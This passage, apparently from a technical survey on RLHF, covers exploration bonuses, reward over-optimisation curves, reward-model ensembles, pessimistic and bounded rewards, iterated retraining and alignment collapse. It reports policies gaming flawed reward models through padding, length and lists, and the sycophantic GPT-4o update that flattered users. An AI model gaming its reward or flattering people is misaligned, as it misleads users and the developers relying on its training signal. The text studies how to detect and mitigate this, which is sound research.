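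The usual theoretical version of the exploration bonus changes how the reward model learns. Among reward functions that fit the labels, it favours those under which the best policy would have a high regularised value. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus has no effect on the policy when there is a KL penalty.

The reason is that labels determine only differences in reward, so we can add any constant to all the rewards for a prompt. For any policy $\pi$, we can choose the constant so that the reward for which $\pi$ is optimal is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The regularised value of $\pi$ under this reward is

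$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0$$

The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, so it can't favour one that explores. Some other penalties give a worse result. If the penalty is the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it discourages exploration.

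Existing methods such as XPO can still explore, because their practical versions depart from this theory. They add a term that lowers the probability of responses the reference policy often writes, which moves probability towards less familiar ones. Li and colleagues turn this into a general recipe, called GEB. In its simplest form with a KL penalty, the bonus is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y|x)\big]$$

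They compute it only on responses that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't push down the winners.

The table shows win rates against the starting model after three rounds of online training with a KL penalty and labels from a reward model. SELM and VPO are other methods with exploration bonuses.

| Method | Mistral, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
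| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

All three versions of GEB beat plain DPO, but by less than three points. XPO and VPO did worse than plain DPO on Llama, so a bonus doesn't reliably help on ordinary prompts.

The advantage was larger on problems where good responses are rare. Li's team removed the mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts and trained on the 12,000 that remained. They counted a test problem as solved if any of sixteen attempts was correct. The average share of problems solved over three benchmarks was 56.9% with plain DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB. A program checked the answers in training, so this result shows the value of exploration when the labels are reliable.

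GEB uses a low reference probability as a sign that a response is unexplored. This is a rough measure because the probability doesn't change as people label more responses, and it is as low for nonsense as for a brilliant answer. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead measures uncertainty from the comparisons. It also criticises bonuses that rely on averages over the current policy's responses. These averages are hard to estimate from limited past data, so a policy may abandon a promising kind of response after a few unlucky labels.

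Its method, DEPO, represents each pair by the difference $\psi$ between the two responses' features, which come from the language model's last layer. The bonus depends on

$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons, $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $V$ invertible. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and features of length one, a kind of difference that people have never compared has $b=1$. After 99 comparisons along that direction, $b$ falls to 0.1.

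DEPO reports consistent improvements over strong baselines. Its practical version computes the bonus on pairs that people have already labelled. This avoids extra sampling and gives more weight to rarely compared kinds of response, but it can't give a bonus to a response that no policy has generated yet. The regret guarantee has a related gap, because it assumes that online sampling already produces differences in every feature direction, and producing them is much of what an exploration method has to do.

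## True reward that rises and then falls

The policy trains against a fixed reward model between batches of human labels. Training for long enough leads to over-optimisation, where the true reward peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, as in the three-response example when $\beta$ became small.

### What counts as over-optimisation

An overfitted reward model has memorised quirks of its training labels, so it does badly on new comparisons of the same kind of response, and testing it on held-out labels reveals the problem. A reward model that passes this test can still lead to over-optimisation, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the training or held-out data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds. Within each group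 of 25, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But as they trained a summarisation policy against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged.

In over-optimisation, the true reward rises above its starting point and then falls, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would keep the gain. If the proxy was useless from the start, the true reward never rises, and stopping early saves only compute. Over-optimisation also differs from slow learning, where more training helps the policy.

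A gap between the two rewards is also not enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues show that every two extra points of proxy reward then bring one extra point of true reward on average. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the true reward never falls. It falls only if the errors grow as the policy changes. For example, a reward model trained on answers of ordinary length may learn that longer is better and then overrate very long answers.

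### Two fitted curves

Gao's team used their gold reward model to measure the shape of the rise and fall. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response that the reward model scores highest out of $n$, and by reinforcement learning using PPO without a KL penalty. For both methods they plotted the gold score against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for a thousand responses.

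Two simple formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of that score. The coefficients $a$ and $b$, which Gao's team write as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means faster improvement, and a larger $b$ means an earlier decline.

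The team found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. For best-of-n, they chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They didn't test the form of the reinforcement learning formula in advance this way, although it extrapolated well from small divergences to larger ones. It can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

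The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten responses to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. A handful of prompts would therefore give a poor idea of where the average peaks.

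### Where the curves peak

The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this gives $a-2bd=0$, so the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$ and its height is $a^2/(4b)$. (The value $a/(2b)$ is the peak's position, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, it gives $a-b\log d-b=0$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

Gao's team show the coefficients only in plots, so the values in this example are made up.

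| | Best-of-n, $a=0.8$, $b=0.16$ | Reinforcement learning, $a=0.6$, $b=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 6.3 nats (about 1,400 responses) | 55 nats |
| Gain in true reward at the peak | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |
| KL at the peak if $b$ is 10% smaller | 7.7 nats | 106 nats |

The last row shows how hard the peak is to predict for reinforcement learning. The ratio $a/b$ appears in an exponent, so a 10% change in $b$ nearly doubles the divergence at the peak. However, the curve is flat near the top. Under the formula, stopping at half the peak's divergence loses 5% of the gain and stopping at twice that divergence loses 8%, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A run that continues to about seven times the peak's divergence loses the whole gain. Even a rough estimate of the peak is therefore useful.

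### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delay the decline. In reinforcement learning, Gao's team could use the same $a$ for every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank steadily as the number of parameters grew. In the formula, a smaller $b$ moves the peak further out and makes it higher.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation, though the comparison covers only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any faster.

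Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would have done. The team warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and in several of the regulariser comparisons described earlier, a penalty did beat no penalty. But most of those comparisons were between final policies, and a penalty can improve a final policy just by stopping it nearer the peak.

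More labels also helped, provided they were new. A reward model trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and also improved the gold scores after optimisation.

Gao's team didn't find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy can gain more on average than

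$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ labelled responses that suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

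This limit grows slowly with the number of comparisons. With $p=1$, it is $3.9\sigma$ for a thousand comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ for a million, an increase of 38%. The formula also suggests that the labels can't support further gains once divergence exceeds about $\log(pM)$, or 14 nats for a million comparisons. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect reward, so true reward may peak at a much higher divergence.

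To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The results are strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker and comes mainly from the larger reward models.

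The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so some of the improvement probably came from covering new topics. The optimisation consisted of best-of-n sampling and reweighting responses that the policy had already generated, with no reinforcement learning.

The theory predicts that the true reward will level off, but not that it will fall. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels. The average reward from this proxy equals the average true reward under every policy, so raising one raises the other. This suggests that the fall seen in practice comes from reward models that score unfamiliar responses higher than the labels justify.

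### The same fall without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a similar method called SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. In many of the runs with the largest model, it peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

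Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao's team had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for any particular equation. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO and showed almost none with the largest model. With the smallest model, win rates began to fall almost at once under all three methods.

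An example from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, shows how training on pairs can go wrong. It uses the same true rewards as before, with A worth 1, B worth 0.5 and C worth 0. The starting policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. There is one label, which prefers A to B. DPO then minimises

$$\log\!\Big(1+\big(\pi(B)/\pi(A)\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

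This loss is lowest whenever $\pi(B)=0$, no matter how the policy splits the remaining probability between A and C. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time therefore fits the label perfectly, even though its average true reward is 0.5, down from 0.675 for the starting policy. The loss has no term for C, so nothing in the data prevents probability from moving to C.

### Finding the turn when nobody can see it

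Outside a simulation, a developer has to infer the peak from indirect evidence. The most direct method is to stop at several checkpoints and ask people to compare the current policy's responses with the starting policy's. If the win rate drops from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints, it takes about 750 comparisons at each before the drop exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. At the price Dubois and colleagues paid, that many comparisons at each of ten checkpoints would cost about $2,250. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also overstates its quality, because the highest measurement is partly due to luck. And if people themselves enjoy a fault such as flattery, more comparisons won't reveal it as a fault.

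A second reward model, kept out of training, is much cheaper to consult, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Eisenstein's team pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds and built reward models on each copy. When one reward model chose the best of several responses, others built on the same copy also overrated its choices, while those built on different copies gave much lower scores. Sharing labels is also a problem. Scores from a large evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models declined less during reinforcement learning than scores from PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. A useful check should therefore use both a different base model and different labels.

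Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can also serve as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the average score of five reward models, and the variance between the models grew to 2.5 to 3 times its initial size. When they subtracted a multiple of the variance from the reward, the variance grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. Under this penalty, low variance is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because training has selected for responses on which the models agree, including some that they all misjudge.

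The KL divergence is easy to track and rises steadily during training, but there is no fixed value at which true reward starts to fall. True reward peaks at very different divergences under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and with reward models of different sizes. A policy can also drift without affecting its quality, or change its behaviour substantially at a small divergence. A developer can use a threshold from an earlier run only if the method, the reward model and the labels are similar.

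Response length is a crude but sometimes useful signal that true reward is falling. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy by PPO with nine versions of the reward. The policies whose responses more than doubled in length won almost none of their comparisons with the starting policy. Three policies whose responses grew by 19% to 34% won between 61% and 71%. But length doesn't reveal every fault. In Rafailov's experiments, correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Eisenstein's team trained one policy for factual accuracy, and its summaries became shorter because leaving out numbers is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

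### Ensembles and their shared errors

A developer can also try to delay the point at which true reward starts to fall. Retraining the reward model on new labels slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Cautious objectives are meant to have a similar effect using the labels already collected.

Several of these use an ensemble. Coste's team trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then combined their scores in three ways. The first takes the average, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

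$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

The table applies the three rules to made-up scores, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2 from all | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bad answer that one model catches | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |
| Padded answer that no model catches | 1.8 from all | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

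The second response scores higher than the good answer under the average, but not under the two cautious rules. The padded answer scores highest under all three rules.

Coste's team used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the data and, in one version of the experiments, flipped a quarter of the labels at random. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles achieved a final gold score about 30% higher than a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under the two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores, the gold score did not fall with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but under the plain average it fell when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it over the 3,000 steps tested also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large,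 which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so one reward model may score every response to a prompt three points higher than another does, which makes the lowest of their scores meaningless. To prevent this, the team added a small training penalty that keeps the scores in each labelled pair centred on zero.

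The ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries, best-of-64 sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that shared one pretrained model reached 87.3%, and one built on five separately pretrained models reached 90%. The choice between averaging and more cautious rules made little difference. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score still fell in some runs, though least often with the separately pretrained ensembles.

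The team then looked for errors shared by all five reward models in the ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. People had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, but all five models extrapolated these preferences in the same direction. Ensembles can measure uncertainty reasonably well near their training data, but far from that data their members may all make the same errors.

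### Pessimistic training

Liu and colleagues developed RPO, the cautious offline method that Huang's team use in TPO. RPO evaluates each policy with an unfavourable reward function that still fits the labels, so a response gains little from a high score that the labels don't support.

Searching over reward functions is impractical for a large model, but Liu and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus an imitation term, $-\eta\log\pi(y|x)$, where $y$ is usually the preferred response and $\eta$ sets the weight. In their one-label example, this term is lowest when the policy always gives A, which rules out the solutions that shift probability to C. The KL weight in DPO can't rule them out, because it changes only the size of the gradient for each labelled pair, whereas the imitation term changes its direction.

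They applied RPO and DPO to two 7-billion-parameter chat models and report that RPO reduced over-optimisation and consistently beat DPO, including on two standard benchmarks. An obvious drawback is that imitation pulls the policy towards the responses people preferred in the dataset, so if both responses in a pair were poor, the policy learns to write the less poor one.

### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how its scores enter training. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a response from the reference policy and passes the difference through the sigmoid function:

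$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reward here is the reward model's estimate, under the Bradley-Terry formula, of the chance that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one. Raising the new response's score from level with the reference to one point above it increases the reward by 0.23, but going from five points above to six adds only 0.004. Training therefore gains little from the very high scores that are most likely to be errors.

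The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter policy after one pass through the training prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged how often each policy beat the starting policy, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Length compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score standardised by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Score clipped to one deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
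| Log of the sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Reward model with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The differences between the policies are very large, but they were measured at the end of training. The policy trained on the unchanged score did better earlier in the run, and a developer who stopped training in time would have lost much less. Clipping failed, which shows that capping the reward isn't always enough. It probably failed because the cap depends on the mean score, so the cap rises as the policy's scores rise.

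PAR also can't correct a wrong ranking, because the sigmoid always gives the higher score the higher reward. In the original three-response example, with B as the reference response and $\beta=0.25$, PAR cuts the probability of C from 64% to 3% and raises the average true reward from 0.30 to 0.63. But shaping works mostly like a stronger KL penalty in this example, because the unchanged scores produce almost the same policy at $\beta=1$, and with PAR at $\beta=0.05$ the probability of C is back up to 65%.

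Some of its benefit in practice may be unrelated to reward errors. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards are harder to predict. Fu's team found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic, so unstable training probably caused part of the collapse under the unchanged score.

One paper suggests stopping when the shaped reward levels off, since the win rate was still high around that point in its experiments. Training already produces this signal, but the sigmoid guarantees a plateau once the reward model prefers nearly every new response to the reference, so the plateau would appear even if the reward model was badly wrong.

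### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-documented case from a developer is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

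OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

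A small change in the mixture of reward signals can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 1.5 points. If ratings have a weight of 35%, flattery loses 0.125 points overall, and at 45% it gains 0.125. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the odds of a flattering response are about 3.5 times lower than under the reference policy at the first weighting and about 3.5 times higher at the second.

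OpenAI published no reward curves, so outsiders can't tell whether quality rose before it fell. OpenAI's account is more consistent with a switch to a worse proxy reward than with too much optimisation of the same one. If the proxy was worse, stopping training sooner would have reduced the flattery but not removed the incentive for it.

The case is stronger evidence about how such problems escape detection. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. These were new human judgements of the policy's own responses, but they were misleading because they shared the bias of the ratings used in training. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It has since promised to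 add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

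## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses

Early stopping, ensembles and bounded rewards limit the harm from a reward error but do not correct it. Retraining the reward model on new labels for the policy's current responses can correct it. These labels should also reveal the error quickly, because a policy that exploits an error produces many examples of it.

In the three-response example, the reward model gives C a score of 2, but C's true reward is 0. If the reference policy writes both responses in each pair, only about 2 in 100 pairs compare C with A or B. The policy trained at $\beta=0.25$ gives C 64% of the time, so if it writes both responses, 46 in 100 pairs do. The reward model predicts that people will choose C over A 73% of the time, but they choose it only 27% of the time. A few dozen of these comparisons are enough to reveal the error.

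Retraining can fail in several ways. People may share the reward model's error, for example by also overrating flattery. The policy's responses may also have become nearly identical. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives C 99.9% of the time, so only about 2 in 1,000 comparisons would be between C and a different response. Once the reward model scores C correctly, the next policy may learn to give another response that the reward model overrates.

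### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues credit Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) with the first use of iterated RLHF. Bai's team wanted to fix a reward model that was unreliable at high scores, where it had few labels. In every round, they restarted the policy from the supervised model, which was trained on example answers.

Wolf's team tested retraining over four rounds on AlpacaFarm instructions, using a policy of 410 million parameters. Each round added 1,000 pairs of responses labeled by the 7-billion-parameter gold model, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps against a new 70-million-parameter reward model. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

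Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the supervised model kept a positive score even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains were small after about three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained under every design. The team also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence.

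The choice of training data mattered most. A reward model trained on the labels from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the newest labels gave lower scores, as did training on a sample from all rounds that was the size of a single round.

By the fourth round, however, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the number of labels alone could explain much of the advantage. A run with 4,000 labels on the starting policy's responses would show how much the freshness of the labels adds, but the experiment didn't include one. The best evidence that fresh labels help comes from the reward models trained only on the newest labels. They had 1,000 labels in both the first and fourth rounds, and the policy did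 much better in the fourth, but this result comes from only four seeds.

A developer can also keep the old reward models instead of the old labels. Wolf's team tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round they performed almost as well as pooling the labels.

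Restarting the policy from the supervised model was the most robust way to begin each round. When the policy instead continued from where it had stopped, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, despite the new labels. The team attribute this to the loss of variety that comes with long optimisation. Moving the policy's parameters part of the way back towards their earlier values brought steady improvement on average, but the most over-optimised seeds did not recover. The drawback of restarting is that each round has to repeat the policy training from earlier rounds.

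### How retraining can reinforce an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make a reward model's errors worse, a failure they call *alignment collapse*. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates and produces more of them. The next labels are then mostly for those responses, so they give little information about other responses. The reward model may learn the right score for the overrated responses while still giving credit to the wrong features, and the policy keeps producing responses with those features.

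A small example shows how a label can strengthen an error. Suppose a response has quality $q$ and padding $p$. Its true reward is $2q$, so padding adds nothing. The reward model's score is $w_q q+w_p p$, with starting weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The policy always gives a single response, chosen to maximize this score minus $(q^2+p^2)/2$, which stands in for the KL penalty. That response has $q=w_q$ and $p=w_p$.

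After each response, a labeller reports the true reward as a number. Each feature's weight in the reward model then changes by half the prediction error times the amount of that feature in the response.

| Labels so far | Weight on quality | Weight on padding | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 1.69 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 2.41 | 2.49 |
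| 3 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 2.59 | 2.58 |
| Many | 1.28 | 0.96 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

The first response is 0.6 points better than the reward model predicted. Because the response contains both quality and padding, the update raises the weights on both, even though only the quality improved the response. The policy then pads more. Eventually the reward model predicts the true reward exactly, so more labels don't change it, but its weight on padding has grown from 0.60 to 0.96.

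Retraining raises the true reward here from 1.60 to 2.56. After subtracting the cost, the policy ends with 1.28 points, while a response with $q=2$ and no padding would earn 2.

Gauthier's team prove a similar result for a true reward that peaks at one ideal response. If the reward model is linear and the policy always gives its single best response, retraining rescales the weights but never changes their ratio. Wolf and colleagues use the term *performatively stable* for a reward model that stays the same when a policy trains against it and people label the result. They suggest such a reward model would not be over-optimised. The final reward model in the table is stable in this sense but still leads to a padded response.

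The error persists because every labelled response has the same ratio of quality to padding, so pooling these labels would not help either. But one label on a response with $q=1$ and no padding would show that quality is worth 2 points. Together with the last row, this implies that padding is worth nothing. A language model samples varied responses, so the labels on them normally contain some evidence of this kind.

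### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to a missing part of the policy's gradient. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters of the reward model after retraining on that policy's responses. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's average proxy reward minus the KL penalty, its value after retraining is $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. The chain rule gives

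$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The term $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The product that follows is the *parameter-steering* term. Changing the policy changes the responses that people label, which changes the next reward model and therefore the policy's score. Including this term is equivalent to giving each response a bonus for how much the policy's average score would rise if the reward model were trained on that response.

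With numerical ratings, such a bonus need not encourage the policy to manipulate the reward model. If a reward model minimises squared error and can freely add a constant to its scores, its errors average zero on its training data. Those data are the policy's own responses, so after retraining, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward, and maximising $F$ means maximising the true objective. In the padding example, the reward model can fit the single response exactly, so the policy would maximise $2q-(q^2+p^2)/2$ and drop the padding.

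This argument doesn't carry over directly to pairwise labels, because they leave the average score undetermined. Gauthier's team derive the same kind of decomposition for pairs, but that doesn't prove that maximising $F$ produces a good policy. They also describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimates, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the full gradient makes the policy correct itself.

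Their proposed correction is *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO). Computing the full steering term would mean inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model. FPO keeps only the effect of training on a response on that response's own score. With numerical ratings, it adds this term to the reward:

$$-\gamma\,\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi \hat r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

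The adjustment lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. It is largest for responses whose scores are most sensitive to small changes in the reward model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets its overall strength.

The formula contains the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation. A practical version replaces it with the change in a response's score between two successive reward models. If retraining lowered the score, the earlier model was probably overrating that response. The version for pairs uses the change in the gap between two responses' scores.

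### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Training ran for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. At each step, the policy generated eight short responses and was trained to imitate one of them. Standard training chose the response with the highest proxy reward, while FPO added its correction before choosing. A frozen copy of the same Llama model generated a reference response and labeled the pair, and the reward model was trained on that label.

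The team then compared the trained policies on all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Qwen3.5-9B judged the answers without information about which policy produced them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true reward against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Practical FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
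| FPO with true reward against practical FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version with the true reward had much more information than standard training. It used the labeller's score for all eight candidates, while standard training learned only from a label on the one it picked. A fairer test would let standard training pick the candidate with the highest true reward.

The "true reward" was also unusual because it measured the probability the frozen Llama model assigned to the words of the response. Using it to pick responses pulls the policy towards responses its starting model would be likely to generate, much as a KL penalty does. Some of the gain may come from this pull rather than from anticipating how the reward model will change.

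The result for practical FPO is more relevant but much weaker. Its win rate was 52.5%, counting each tie as half a win, with a one-sided $p$-value of 0.029 and only one training seed. The approximation worked as intended in this run, since in 93% of cases it matched the labeller on whether the reward model was overrating a response. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed near 49% for all three policies, so FPO did not noticeably damage general ability.

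The published comparisons don't include the untrained Llama model, so they can't show whether standard training made the policy worse, as it would under alignment collapse. The judge's instructions also penalised confident falsehoods, which favours cautious responses. In one published example, FPO with the true reward responded that it had no information about a Gulf state called "the United what?", while the other two policies answered correctly.

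### How far the premises hold

The derivation of the steering term assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. Otherwise, retraining on the same responses could produce different reward models, and the derivative $d\phi^*/d\theta$ may not exist.

Gauthier's team checked this in a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model. They measured the curvature of the loss at 81 points during training and found a direction of downward curvature at every one. Their simplified correction pointed in almost the same direction as one that used the full curvature matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions), but the fuller formula also assumes that the loss has no downward curvature.

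The Llama experiment fits the assumption better because only the reward model's last layer was trainable, and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in that layer's weights. But this reward model can only reweight its existing features. If none of them separates good answers from padded ones, the model can't learn to do so, however many labels it is trained on.

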